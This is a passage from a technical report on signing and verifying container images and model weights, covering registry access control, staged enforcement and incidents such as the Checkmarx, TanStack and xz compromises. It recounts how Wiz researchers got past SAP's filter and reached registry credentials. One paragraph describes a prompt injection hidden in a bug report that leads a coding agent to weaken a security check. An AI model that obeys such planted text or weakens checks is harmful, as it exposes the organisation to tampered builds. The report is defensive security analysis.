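A practical solution is to sign a model only when it moves from the experiment tracker to the registry, which avoids signing the 719 unused checkpoints. The platform team can be responsible for that step, so researchers don't need to learn a signing tool. However, the signature doesn't protect the model before it reaches the registry.

Delaying signing may also cause more problems for models than for images. A company can often rebuild an old image from its source code and sign the result. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that repeating a training run doesn't reliably produce the same checkpoint, so the original records are the only authoritative account of how it was made. If nobody signed last year's model or kept a trusted digest, the company can sign its current copy but can't prove that it matches the model the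 training team produced.

### Why sign if nobody checks?

A signature prevents an attack only if a machine refuses to run something without one. For a team deciding whether to sign, the benefit is roughly:

benefit = chance that a machine stops a bad artifact × damage avoided

If no cluster enforces signatures, signing an image can't stop a tampered one from running. The signature may still help an investigator after an attack, but the team does the work now and may never see a result, so it has a reason to wait for enforcement. The people who run the clusters have a reason to wait until more images are signed. If 240 of a company's 400 images are signed, a strict rule would block the other 160, including good ones.

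The interviews in the general study fit this explanation. One interviewee said that everyone on the team signs their code changes, but that not much would happen if someone stopped. Another, whose company had begun to sign its containers, asked, "Great, we signed containers, but now what?" Four interviewees described signing as mainly a way to meet someone else's requirements.

Dynatrace, which makes monitoring software, signs the images it publishes on supported public registries but not those on its own built-in registry, according to its documentation, which gives no reason. One possible reason is weak demand, since an interviewee at another company said few customers were excited about its signed images.

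Managers face a similar problem, because when signing works, they see the same thing as when nobody attacks. One interviewee wondered whether senior management thought engineers' time on signing was well spent. The two people who reported a lack of management incentive both worked for companies whose main products weren't security products. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but a security company can at least use its own signing to attract customers.

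Outside rules can give organisations the missing incentive to sign. Block has to meet financial-reporting and payment-card standards, and its signature checks provide evidence that only approved builds run. At one interviewee's company, a senior executive has to attest that each release is what the company says it is and could be sued personally if it isn't. The interviewee called signing a very high priority at the company. But if a rule requires only signatures, organisations may sign without anyone checking the signatures. Kalu and colleagues report that standards had no direct effect on whether the interviewees' organisations adopted signing, though a few interviewees said standards or regulations had helped their organisations choose Sigstore.

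A company has an advantage over a public registry because the same managers direct the teams that build images and the teams that run the clusters. Datadog and Yahoo both added signing to shared build systems, so individual product teams didn't have to decide whether it was worth their time. Both companies also built their own checks to verify the signatures. But managers have to fund both signing and verification before the signatures have stopped any attacks.

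## Is access control on the registry enough without signatures?

Signing and verification cost money before they stop any attack, so a manager might reasonably prefer to spend that money on tighter control over who can push to the registry. No study compares the two approaches. The evidence comes from practitioners' opinions, a position paper, attacks on public registries, and two reports by researchers who got into the internal registries of AI services.

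### The case for skipping signatures

Suppose the company protects its internal registry in these ways:

- Only the build system can push images, with a credential that expires after an hour.
- Every connection is encrypted.
- Deployment files refer to images by digest, and a second engineer has to approve any change to them.
- A separate system keeps a log of every push.

An intruder who steals the push credential can move the "prod" tag to a malicious ranker, but no machine will run it unless the intruder also gets its digest into a deployment file. Inside this one registry, a signature check makes a difference mainly against someone in this position:

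can push + can change the pinned digest + can't sign

Very few people may be able to replace an image in the registry without also being able to sign it. If the build system also signs the images and updates the digests automatically, an intruder who takes it over can build a malicious image, sign it and update the digest, so the signature adds no protection.

Permissions also protect against theft and deletion, which signatures can't prevent. An intruder with enough access can steal or delete a language model whether or not it is signed.

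Companies that have been attacked put much of their effort into controlling access. Checkmarx (2026), the security company whose scanner images an attacker replaced in April, revoked all publishing permissions and its older GitHub tokens, then moved to login-based authentication. Docker advises publishers to limit each token to one registry, shorten credential lifetimes, and separate personal accounts from publishing accounts. A company can do most of this without the key management and policy work that signing requires.

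Some practitioners also rank good records above signatures. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 18 people, and seven of them, from six organisations, thought that a signature alone doesn't sufficiently guarantee where software came from. They valued signatures mainly in combination with attestations and lists of a program's components. One put "accurate metadata collection and centralization" first and said that such data is useful even without signatures. If a flaw turns up in a common library, the company can use records of each image's contents, but not signatures, to find which of its 400 images to rebuild.

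Ten interviewees, from nine organisations, thought signing was strong enough on its own. The interviews are not a case for leaving a registry unsigned, since all 18 interviewees' organisations sign their products. Unsigned records are weak evidence after an attack, because someone who can replace an image may be able to replace its record too. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) reports that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, requires signatures on statements about how software was built and what it contains.

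### Where the registry's protections stop

Kalu and Davis argue for signing because a registry's logins, permissions and logs protect a file only while the registry holds it. Anyone can still check the signature of a copy on another server. Kalu and Davis consider signing more important as more parties handle the file on its way to the user. They call it optional at most when a producer delivers directly to a user, optional to important when a registry stands between them, and important once a mirror, cache or offline transfer is involved.

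The company's artifacts might take any of these paths:

```
own image:          build system → registry → machine
isolated network:   build system → registry → disk → local registry → machine
outside image:      publisher → Docker Hub → internal mirror → machine
```

The argument for signatures is weakest for a company's own images, because the company controls every system they pass through and its permissions apply at each one. The argument is much stronger for outside images. Many internal registries also mirror Docker Hub, and strict push permissions don't keep a malicious image out of a mirror, because the mirror normally fetches images itself, under its own account.

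Pinned digests can also verify a copy from any source, which complicates the argument. Kalu and Davis use "signing" broadly enough to include a list of digests that the publisher distributes through a channel it controls and authenticates. A protected repository of deployment files nearly fits that definition. Their paper is therefore a better argument against relying on permissions alone than against combining them with pinned digests.

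The difference between a digest and a signature matters most on the isolated network. If the company ships each release's digest on the same disk as the image, anyone who tampers with the disk can change both. The company has to deliver the public key for checking signatures only once, so it can use a safer route.

A signature can also outlast the registry. Suppose the company restores last year's language model from a backup after the old registry and its logs are gone. A signature stored with the files would still show who approved them, as long as someone kept the public key and evidence of when the files were signed.

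Kalu and Davis assume for their main argument that connections to a registry are secure and that the registry is well protected, but they then question the second assumption. In 2013 an intruder broke into RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby code, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016 RubyGems disclosed a fault that could have let someone replace certain uploaded files. These examples show that access control on a registry can fail, but the paper doesn't measure how often, and it has no data on internal registries.

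Permissions and pinned digests can be enough for an image that the company builds, stores and runs in one place, if different accounts control the registry and the deployment files. The company should start by signing the artifacts that move through more places, such as a model that passes through several file buckets.

### Attackers and controls

A company can also use build provenance to help decide what may run, because a verifier can compare the source repository, branch, build steps and settings in the signed record with the expected values. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a draft from an industry framework for securing software production, gives examples of builds that this comparison would reject, including builds from a copy of the source repository, from an experimental branch, or with unexpected settings.

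The table compares four controls, on the assumption that machines reject anything that fails a check, that the push credential doesn't also allow signing, and that the build system signs the provenance record itself.

| Who or what changes the artifact | Does access control prevent it? | Does a pinned digest? | Does a verified signature? | Does verified build provenance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a credential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
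| An outsider with a stolen push credential | No, but narrow permissions limit the damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An insider with push permission | No | Yes, unless the insider can edit the pin | Yes, unless the insider can sign | Yes, unless the insider can change the approved source |
| A registry administrator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A compromised build system | No | No | No, if it signs whatever it builds | Only if the attack leaves something unexpected in the record |
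| A copy job that damages the file | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns apply to new or altered content. A pinned digest is the only one of the three checks that also blocks an old signed build with a known flaw.

Provenance can help catch a bad build from an authorised person or pipeline when a signature alone would not. Suppose the ranker's pipeline lets whoever starts it choose compiler options, and an insider chooses one that removes a login check. The image still has a valid signature from the approved pipeline. But the provenance record includes the option, so a verifier configured to allow no extra options rejects the image.

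In 2024 developers discovered that a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, had hidden malicious code in the release archive but not in the public source repository. The maintainer was authorised to make releases, so the archive would have passed a signature check. Nesbitt points out that a rule requiring the archive to match the tagged source would have rejected it.

### When the build system signs what it is given

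Provenance is much less useful if the attacker is inside the approved pipeline. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 npm packages belonging to TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how they did it:

1. An attacker proposed a change to TanStack's source code. A badly configured job ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
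2. That code planted files in a cache that the release job also used.
3. When the release job ran, the planted files took its login token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages carried valid signed provenance with the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a policy that required exactly those values would have accepted them. Both release runs ended in failure, yet new packages appeared while they were running. This was the only anomaly, and the provenance did not record it. An alert for new packages appearing during a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes, but the usual verification tools don't check for this.

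The same method could work against an internal registry. If the ranker's release job shares a cache with jobs that test unreviewed changes, someone who can propose a change might gain access to the release job's signing identity. Signing "ranker:prod" wouldn't stop a malicious build, because the signature would carry the approved pipeline's identity.

The defence is to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 of SLSA's build requirements forbids one build from planting files in another's cache and keeps the signing key out of reach of every build. Some reports said the TanStack packages met that level, including one from the security company StepSecurity, which is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The SLSA project replies that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation. The project has an interest in defending its framework,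 but its published rules do forbid this kind of cache sharing.

Nesbitt notes that in the SolarWinds attack, the signing key for the build step would have been on the compromised server. Instead of relying on such a key, a policy could require two independent machines to build the same source and produce identical output. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains that this is hard for many programs because compilers insert timestamps and parallel steps finish in varying order. The paper's system runs the build once, in a virtual machine that the processor isolates from its host, and the processor signs evidence of the build. Someone who controls the host's software then can't alter the build unnoticed. But the system doesn't check whether the source code is safe, so it would build and record a backdoor that was already there.

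An AI agent that holds build credentials can cause a similar problem without anyone breaking in. Suppose an agent fixes bugs in the ranker and can start its release pipeline. A malicious instruction hidden in a bug report leads the agent to weaken a security check, and the pipeline builds and signs the result. The signature correctly identifies the pipeline, but it doesn't show why the agent made the change or whether the change is any good. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, add that once the agent's session ends, there is no colleague to question. They work for JFrog, which sells registries, and propose a signed record linking each change to the agent's session, which a release check can require. They give no results from using the design and acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't make the record true or complete. For automated accounts, SLSA recommends a simpler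 safeguard, which is to have two people review every change, not counting the robot.

### The stolen credential at Checkmarx

Docker Hub's access control worked as designed during the attack on Checkmarx's KICS scanner, but it didn't stop the attacker, who logged in with a stolen push credential that was still valid. Attackers had earlier compromised Trivy, another security scanner, and through it gained access to Checkmarx's GitHub repositories on 19 March 2026. Checkmarx discovered this on 23 March and replaced the credentials it thought were exposed, but cached ones still worked 30 days later, on 22 April (McCarthy, 2026, *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*).

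Checkmarx said the malicious images were available for 28 minutes, from 12:31 to 12:59 UTC. It told customers that the attack had not overwritten earlier safe versions, while Docker reported that it had overwritten five existing tags. Both statements can be true, because moving a tag leaves the old content available under its digest. But a customer who requested "v2.1.20" by tag during those 28 minutes received the malicious image. Customers were safe only if they used an earlier digest, or already had a copy and didn't download it again.

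Pinning a digest wouldn't have protected a team that was upgrading, because the attacker also created a new tag, v2.1.21, which looked like the next release. A team that pinned that tag's digest that afternoon would have pinned the malware.

An enforced signature check would have protected that team only if Checkmarx signed its genuine releases and the attackers were unable to sign theirs. Neither company's account shows that either condition was met. Checkmarx advises customers to "validate signatures", but doesn't state whether the KICS images had any before the attack. The attackers also published a malicious GitHub Action in Checkmarx's name that afternoon, so they may have had enough access to run one of its pipelines. But they built the KICS images from their own repository, which suggests that they either couldn't use Checkmarx's pipeline for this or didn't need to.

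Checking provenance is more likely to work in this case. Docker's staff identified the malicious images by their recorded source repository. A cluster that accepted KICS only if its recorded source was Checkmarx's repository could have made the same check automatically and refused to start the image. Permissions on the company's internal registry wouldn't have helped if its mirror had fetched KICS during those 28 minutes.

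A file bucket is exposed to the same kind of attack, which matters for the company's language model. According to SLSA, the attacker who compromised Codecov, a code-testing service, used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to a bucket that users downloaded from directly. Nesbitt writes that comparing the file with the build job's signed record would have revealed the change.

### Write access at SAP and Hugging Face

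Push credentials can also leak inside an organisation, as Wiz found in its 2024 research on SAP's AI service. As customers, the researchers could run their own code on SAP's cluster, but a filter blocked access to the internal network. SAP's admission controller stopped them from running as an administrator but allowed any other user ID. They chose 1337, the filter's own ID, and got past the filter because it did not block its own traffic. On the internal network, they found Tiller, an old installation service for Kubernetes that exposed credentials for the registry and for SAP's Artifactory server, which stores other build files.

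If SAP's clusters had enforced signatures, they would have refused any image that an intruder altered in the registry, unless the intruder could also sign images. But Tiller also accepted installation commands, and the researchers used it to become administrators of the whole cluster. An administrator can switch off the admission controller that checks signatures, so signatures would not have protected that cluster, though they could still have protected others that used the same registry. Signatures also would not have protected the customers' cloud credentials, which the researchers could read in plain text.

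Wiz doesn't mention signatures, so we don't know whether SAP used them or whether a signing key was among the exposed secrets. Wiz says an attacker could have altered images but does not report trying this itself. SAP took nearly four months to fix every vulnerability, from the first report on 25 January to 15 May, and Wiz bypassed the first fix during that time. A second line of defence is useful in such a period, even for a company that intends to rely on access control.

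Wiz found a simpler weakness at Hugging Face that same year. Customers of Hugging Face's Spaces service supply instructions for building a container image, and Hugging Face runs the build. The researchers added their own commands to the instructions, which let them reach an internal registry that also stored other customers' images. They could download or overwrite any of those images.

Signatures would have helped only if the verifier checked that each image was signed for the particular customer's application it was about to run. An attacker on Spaces is also a customer, so if Hugging Face's build service signed every image it built, the attacker's image would have a genuine signature. The attacker could copy that image over another customer's, and a verifier that accepted anything from the build service would run it. A service that signed whatever it found in the registry wouldn't help,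 because it would sign the replacement. Wiz's report doesn't cover whether Hugging Face signed these images or checked them before running them.

Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and limiting access to them, which was the right repair to make first. If each build could read and write only its own customer's part of the registry, the attacker couldn't have overwritten or copied anyone else's images. A signature check could have stopped the overwritten images from running, but it couldn't have prevented the copying.

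## How can an organisation start enforcing signatures without stopping its deployments?

If the example company set all its clusters tonight to refuse unsigned images, most services would keep working, because an admission controller doesn't stop containers that are already running. Failures would appear over the following days. If 160 of the 400 images in use had no signature, each of those would fail the next time a cluster had to start it on another machine, perhaps after a hardware fault at night.

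Companies can avoid stopping deployments by introducing enforcement in stages. Advice on this comes mainly from Google and Block, which enforce such checks on their own production systems, and from developers of verification tools. No study appears to have compared rollout plans, so the thresholds below are only examples.

### Six steps for the example company

| Step | What the company does | What must be true before the next step |
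|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists every image and model that runs, by digest | Each has an owner |
| 2. Sign new builds | Adds signing to the shared build pipeline | Every new build passes verification for two weeks |
| 3. Clear the backlog | Rebuilds, signs or retires unsigned artifacts | At least 99% of running artifacts would pass |
| 4. Audit | Verifies every start and logs failures | One group of services has had 3,000 starts without a false failure, over at least a month |
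| 5. Enforce for that group | Refuses failures there | A month passes without a serious outage caused by the verifier |
| 6. Widen | Adds one group at a time | Each new group meets the conditions for steps 4 and 5 |

The measure for the third step is the pass rate:

pass rate = running artifacts that would pass ÷ all running artifacts

today: 240 ÷ 400 = 60%

The inventory should start from the machines, because the registry also holds thousands of old builds that nobody runs. It has to cover at least a month, or it will miss jobs that run only at month-end. For each model, the company records the root digest and the servers that load the model.

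For the second step, *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) recommends signing immediately after the build and letting only the signing job request a login token. Bisi is writing about signed lists of a program's components, and says most projects to introduce them fail just after this step because nobody verifies the signatures at deployment. The company should therefore set a date for the audit before it signs anything.

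The backlog takes more judgement. Suppose the pipeline can rebuild 130 of the 160 unsigned images, 20 come from outside publishers, and 10 have no usable source code. The team has to retest the rebuilt images because they may contain newer libraries. For the outside images, the copy job can verify the publisher's signature, where there is one, and add the company's own. A separate "legacy" identity could sign the last ten, with the policy accepting its signatures only for those digests and only until a fixed date. If the release pipeline signed them instead, its signature would no longer show that the pipeline had built the image.

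In the fourth step, a low failure count can mislead. CNCF suggests first running its runtime plugin in a mode that never blocks containers and counts the ones that fail. But the suggested first policy also allows images that have no signed statements, so these aren't counted as failures until an administrator tightens the policy for a namespace. To find out what enforcement would block, a company has to audit with the strict policy it intends to enforce.

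Google also began with monitoring. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that this exposed existing problems but left the operations team spending more time fixing issues than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces almost immediately, after briefly checking that the rules are right. The example company can do the same, because a new service has no backlog. If every new service starts under enforcement, the number of services to convert later stops growing.

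For its first group, Google asked a few service owners who saw an immediate benefit to volunteer before it made anything mandatory. It then set up a change management team and named an accountable owner in each product team. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* says that finding these owners affected the success rate more than anything else. For the last step, Lees and Chuvakin recommend policies that cover a whole part of the organisation, so that they apply to new projects automatically.

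Later changes need the same care. The Kubernetes project reports that when it moved its signatures to a single region, it first added support for the new location, then deployed that support and confirmed that verification worked. It removed the old copying job only after that. The company can follow this order whenever it changes a signer, a signature format or a registry address.

### What false refusals cost

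Suppose the company makes 2,000 deployments a day and its verifier wrongly refuses 0.1% of them:

2,000 × 0.001 = 2 a day, or 730 a year

If an engineer takes half an hour to sort out each mistaken refusal, 730 of them a year take 365 hours. The effect on engineers' habits may matter more. A real attack might come once in several years, so nearly every refusal they see will be a mistake, and they will learn to override refusals.

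An automatic retry removes most of these refusals if the faults are brief and unrelated:

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.002 a day, or one every 500 days

Block's verifier caches refusals but not brief network faults, and it treats unrecognised errors as temporary so that a retry can still succeed. Retries can't fix a policy that names the wrong pipeline, or a copy job that lost the signature.

Faults also come in clusters. The company makes 2,000 deployments a day, or about 83 an hour, so a 30-minute outage of a verifier that fails closed would block about 42, as many as scattered errors block in three weeks. This is a good reason to run several copies of the verifier and monitor them closely. Block has alerts for an unusual number of rejections, slow responses and missing copies of its controller. Its verifier normally fails closed but can fail open in system namespaces, where blocking a component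 could bring down the cluster, and another alert covers that case.

Audit mode shows in advance whether the error rate is tolerable. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false failures in 3,000 independent starts would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A run of 3,000 starts without a failure is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. The whole company would reach that number in a day and a half, but a group with 100 starts a day would need a month. The calculation doesn't cover outages, which may not happen during the trial. The company can test for them by shutting down the verifier in a test cluster.

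### Emergency exceptions and permanent exemptions

Suppose the ranker breaks at 03:00 while the signing service is down. An engineer has a fix but can't sign it, so the search service stays offline unless there is a way to bypass the signature check.

Google's developers can use an emergency flag to deploy a job that doesn't meet its policy. According to Google Cloud, whoever uses the flag must submit a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another process looks for jobs that don't meet their current policy, including those started with the flag, and alerts their owners.

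Google's product for outside customers has a similar "breakglass" setting, which Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes as an annotation in the deployment that also appears in the audit log. Anyone who can edit the deployment, including an intruder, could add the annotation. The check can then only help to detect an attack by that person, not prevent it, so the alert has to reach somebody outside the team who will act on it quickly. If nobody removes the annotation after the emergency, later images in the same deployment could also skip the check.

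A safer exception is narrow and ends by itself:

```
image:     registry.example/ranker@sha256:c41e…
cluster:   search production
reason:    ranker down, signing service unavailable
approved:  on-call engineer, security engineer
expires:   24 hours after approval
```

Because the exception names a digest, it doesn't admit whatever an intruder later pushes as "ranker:prod". When the exception expires, the running container keeps running but can't be started again, so if its machine fails in the 25th hour, the ranker goes down again. The team needs a warning several hours before the expiry so it has time to deploy a signed build.

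Permanent exemptions weaken enforcement more than emergencies do because they accumulate. Suppose the company exempts 20 of its 400 images, or 5%. If one of them is a monitoring helper that runs beside every service, the exempt images could account for half of all container starts. The enforcement rate would then be only 50%, even though the policy covers 95% of images.

Exempting a whole repository is riskier than exempting a single digest, because anyone who can push to that repository can supply an unchecked image. Block's sample policy skips verification for exempt images and for those from allowlisted repositories. CNCF's plugin can exclude images by name pattern, which is convenient for the cluster's own components, but the pattern can easily be too broad.

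Google limits the harm from exemptions by tying each policy to a service's identity, which also determines what data the service can reach. It requires the check for identities that can reach user data, but a service without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or, in rare cases, no check. A company without such a system can at least give every exemption an owner and an end date, and count each workload start under an exemption as unenforced in reports to management.

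### One signature in place of many checks

Images from outside the organisation make enforcement harder because each publisher builds and signs in its own way. The Kubernetes project has signed its images since version 1.24, but the signature shows only that an image went through the official promotion process. To check how an image was built, a user also has to know who builds it, which identity signs its provenance, which builder the provenance names and which repository the source came from. Few people do this in practice, according to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026). On 28 October 2026 the project announced a remedy for images in its public registry.

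The project's image promoter, the program that publishes approved images, now makes these checks itself. It records the result in a verification summary, which is a signed statement that an artifact met a stated policy. The project's documentation from Kubernetes gives a command for checking the summary, which succeeds only if:

- the promoter's account for summaries signed it;
- it names the promoter as the verifier;
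- its result is "PASSED";
- it claims at least level 1 of SLSA's build requirements, the lowest that calls for provenance.

For a company that uses images from 30 Kubernetes projects, this replaces up to 120 settings, four per project, with one set. According to the documentation, the level check applies to images from releases published since v1.38.0-beta.0, so requiring a summary for every image would block older ones.

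A summary saves users from having to judge each builder, but they have to trust the people who run the promoter. Those people must know the right builder for every project, write a sound policy and protect the signing account. SLSA's *Verification Summary* describes this as delegating complex policy decisions to a trusted party. Users may not have access to the underlying records, which keeps the supplier's build process confidential but stops users from repeating the check.

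The builders' provenance still has to be accurate, because the promoter relies on it. Anyone who steals the promoter's summary account can sign false summaries that will pass for every project. The project signs images and summaries from separate accounts, so a company can require both signatures. But the account addresses show that both belong to the same Google Cloud project, and an administrator of that project might be able to use either.

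The example company's ten clusters need 200 entries to recognise 20 teams, and it could use the same design internally to reduce that number. The job that promotes images to the production registry could check the 20 identities and sign a summary. The job would then need 20 entries and each cluster one, for a total of 30. CNCF suggests that a build pipeline could produce such summaries. They give more protection if a separate account signs them, since a compromised pipeline would otherwise approve its own output.

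### Companies that enforce checks internally

Google has published the fullest account of enforcement. Its check, Binary Authorization for Borg, applies to all services on Borg, the internal system that runs Google's containers. Lees and Chuvakin say Borg runs more than 4 billion containers a week.

When somebody submits a job, Borg's controller asks the authorisation system whether the job meets its service's policy. The job gets the certificate it uses to prove its identity to other services only after this check. By default, Google must be able to trace the image to source code in its main repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed the code. The same rule applies to settings supplied at deployment, such as command-line options, which an image signature doesn't cover.

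Most teams at Google already used one source repository, one review process and one build system, which is unusual, and Google Cloud says this made adoption easier. The second step will probably take much longer at a company whose teams use five build systems.

Block and Datadog also refuse images that fail verification. Block's verifier passes signed details of the build to its policy, including the repository, branch and build system, so a rule can reject an image that has a trusted signature but came from the wrong build system. Chen, writing for Datadog, advises verifying at several points, because an early check gives developers faster feedback and a late one protects the image for longer.

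The three companies' accounts show that enforcement is possible at very large scale, but none of the companies reports how often its verifier wrongly refuses an image or describes an attack that the check stopped.

### Checking model weights before loading

Google Cloud says little about models. It notes that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code and that Google uses other controls for this code, but it doesn't describe them.

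The most detailed public account comes from a company that serves models rather than a leading developer of them. Tinfoil (2026) runs models inside secure enclaves, which are areas of a machine that its operator can't read or alter. It checks the weights each time the server reads them from disk:

1. Tinfoil packs a particular version of the model into a read-only disk image.
2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and builds a Merkle tree from them, as Sentry does.
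3. It puts the tree's final digest, the root hash, in the enclave's start-up settings. The hardware signs a report that covers these settings, so customers can check which model the enclave accepts.
4. Whenever the server program reads a block, the Linux kernel hashes it and compares the result with the tree. If they don't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

Tinfoil considered checking a signature once after download, but someone who controls the host machine could change the disk afterwards. The method it uses instead protects every later read and requires no changes to the server program.

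In Tinfoil's tests on a fast disk, loading took about 80% longer. For the example company's 140 GB model on a disk that reads 3 GB per second, loading would take about 84 seconds instead of 47. A separate check before loading could add a longer delay, because it has to read all 140 GB before the server reads them again. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the method adds no delay.

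This is a pinned digest rather than a signature, so someone still has to decide that the root hash is the right one. The company could use both by verifying the training team's OMS signature when it builds the disk image, then having the kernel check each read against the root hash.

No developer of leading AI models appears to have published an account of verifying signatures on its weights before loading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) comes fairly close, but it is a reference design rather than a description of working servers. In it, a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the hardware proves that an approved program is running. That check covers the program that loads the weights, not who approved the weights, and is mainly meant to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes controls the company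 uses, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights and a list of programs allowed on endpoint devices. These make weights harder to steal and perhaps harder to tamper with, but they don't establish that a server checks what it loads.

The model signing at NVIDIA and IBM concerns publication, and IBM still calls its own experimental.

The example company can introduce model checks in the same order as image checks. CoSAI recommends that model registries verify signatures between upload and download. This is a convenient first step because no server has to wait for the result. Next, the start-up script can verify the model, log any failure and load it anyway. When the company turns on enforcement, it should replace one server at a time and keep each old server running until its replacement has loaded the model. A faulty check then delays a release instead of taking down all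 500 machines.

### Testing that the cluster refuses bad artifacts

The most basic of the tests suggested earlier for finding faults can run in production with a harmless image that prints one line and exits. The company needs four versions of it:

| Version | How to make it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The release pipeline builds and signs it | It runs |
| Unsigned | An engineer pushes it without a signature | Refused, no signature |
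| Wrong identity | An engineer signs it with a personal account | Refused, signer not approved |
| Altered | An engineer changes a file in the good version and attaches the good version's signature | Refused, digest doesn't match |

The test includes the good version because a cluster that can't download anything from the repository would also appear to refuse the other three. The tester has to read the error message for the same reason, since a refusal caused by a wrong password doesn't show that the cluster checks signatures. The last test needs the old signature attached because an altered image has a new digest and would otherwise only repeat the unsigned test.

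Block runs similar tests on every proposed change to its verifier. It signs new images, tries to deploy them and reads the decisions from Kubernetes' audit logs. The cluster must admit an image signed with the right key and carrying the right build details, and refuse one with no signature, the wrong key or the wrong build system. These tests use local registries and a simulated key service, so they can find faults in the code but not mistakes in a live cluster's settings. The example company should therefore also try its four images in every production cluster. It could also try to deploy the unsigned one every day and raise an alarm if it starts.

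For the language model, the tester copies the folder, changes one byte in a weight file and points a spare server at the copy. The server should stop before it loads any weights. It should also reject a copy without "model.sig" and one that a researcher signed with a personal account.
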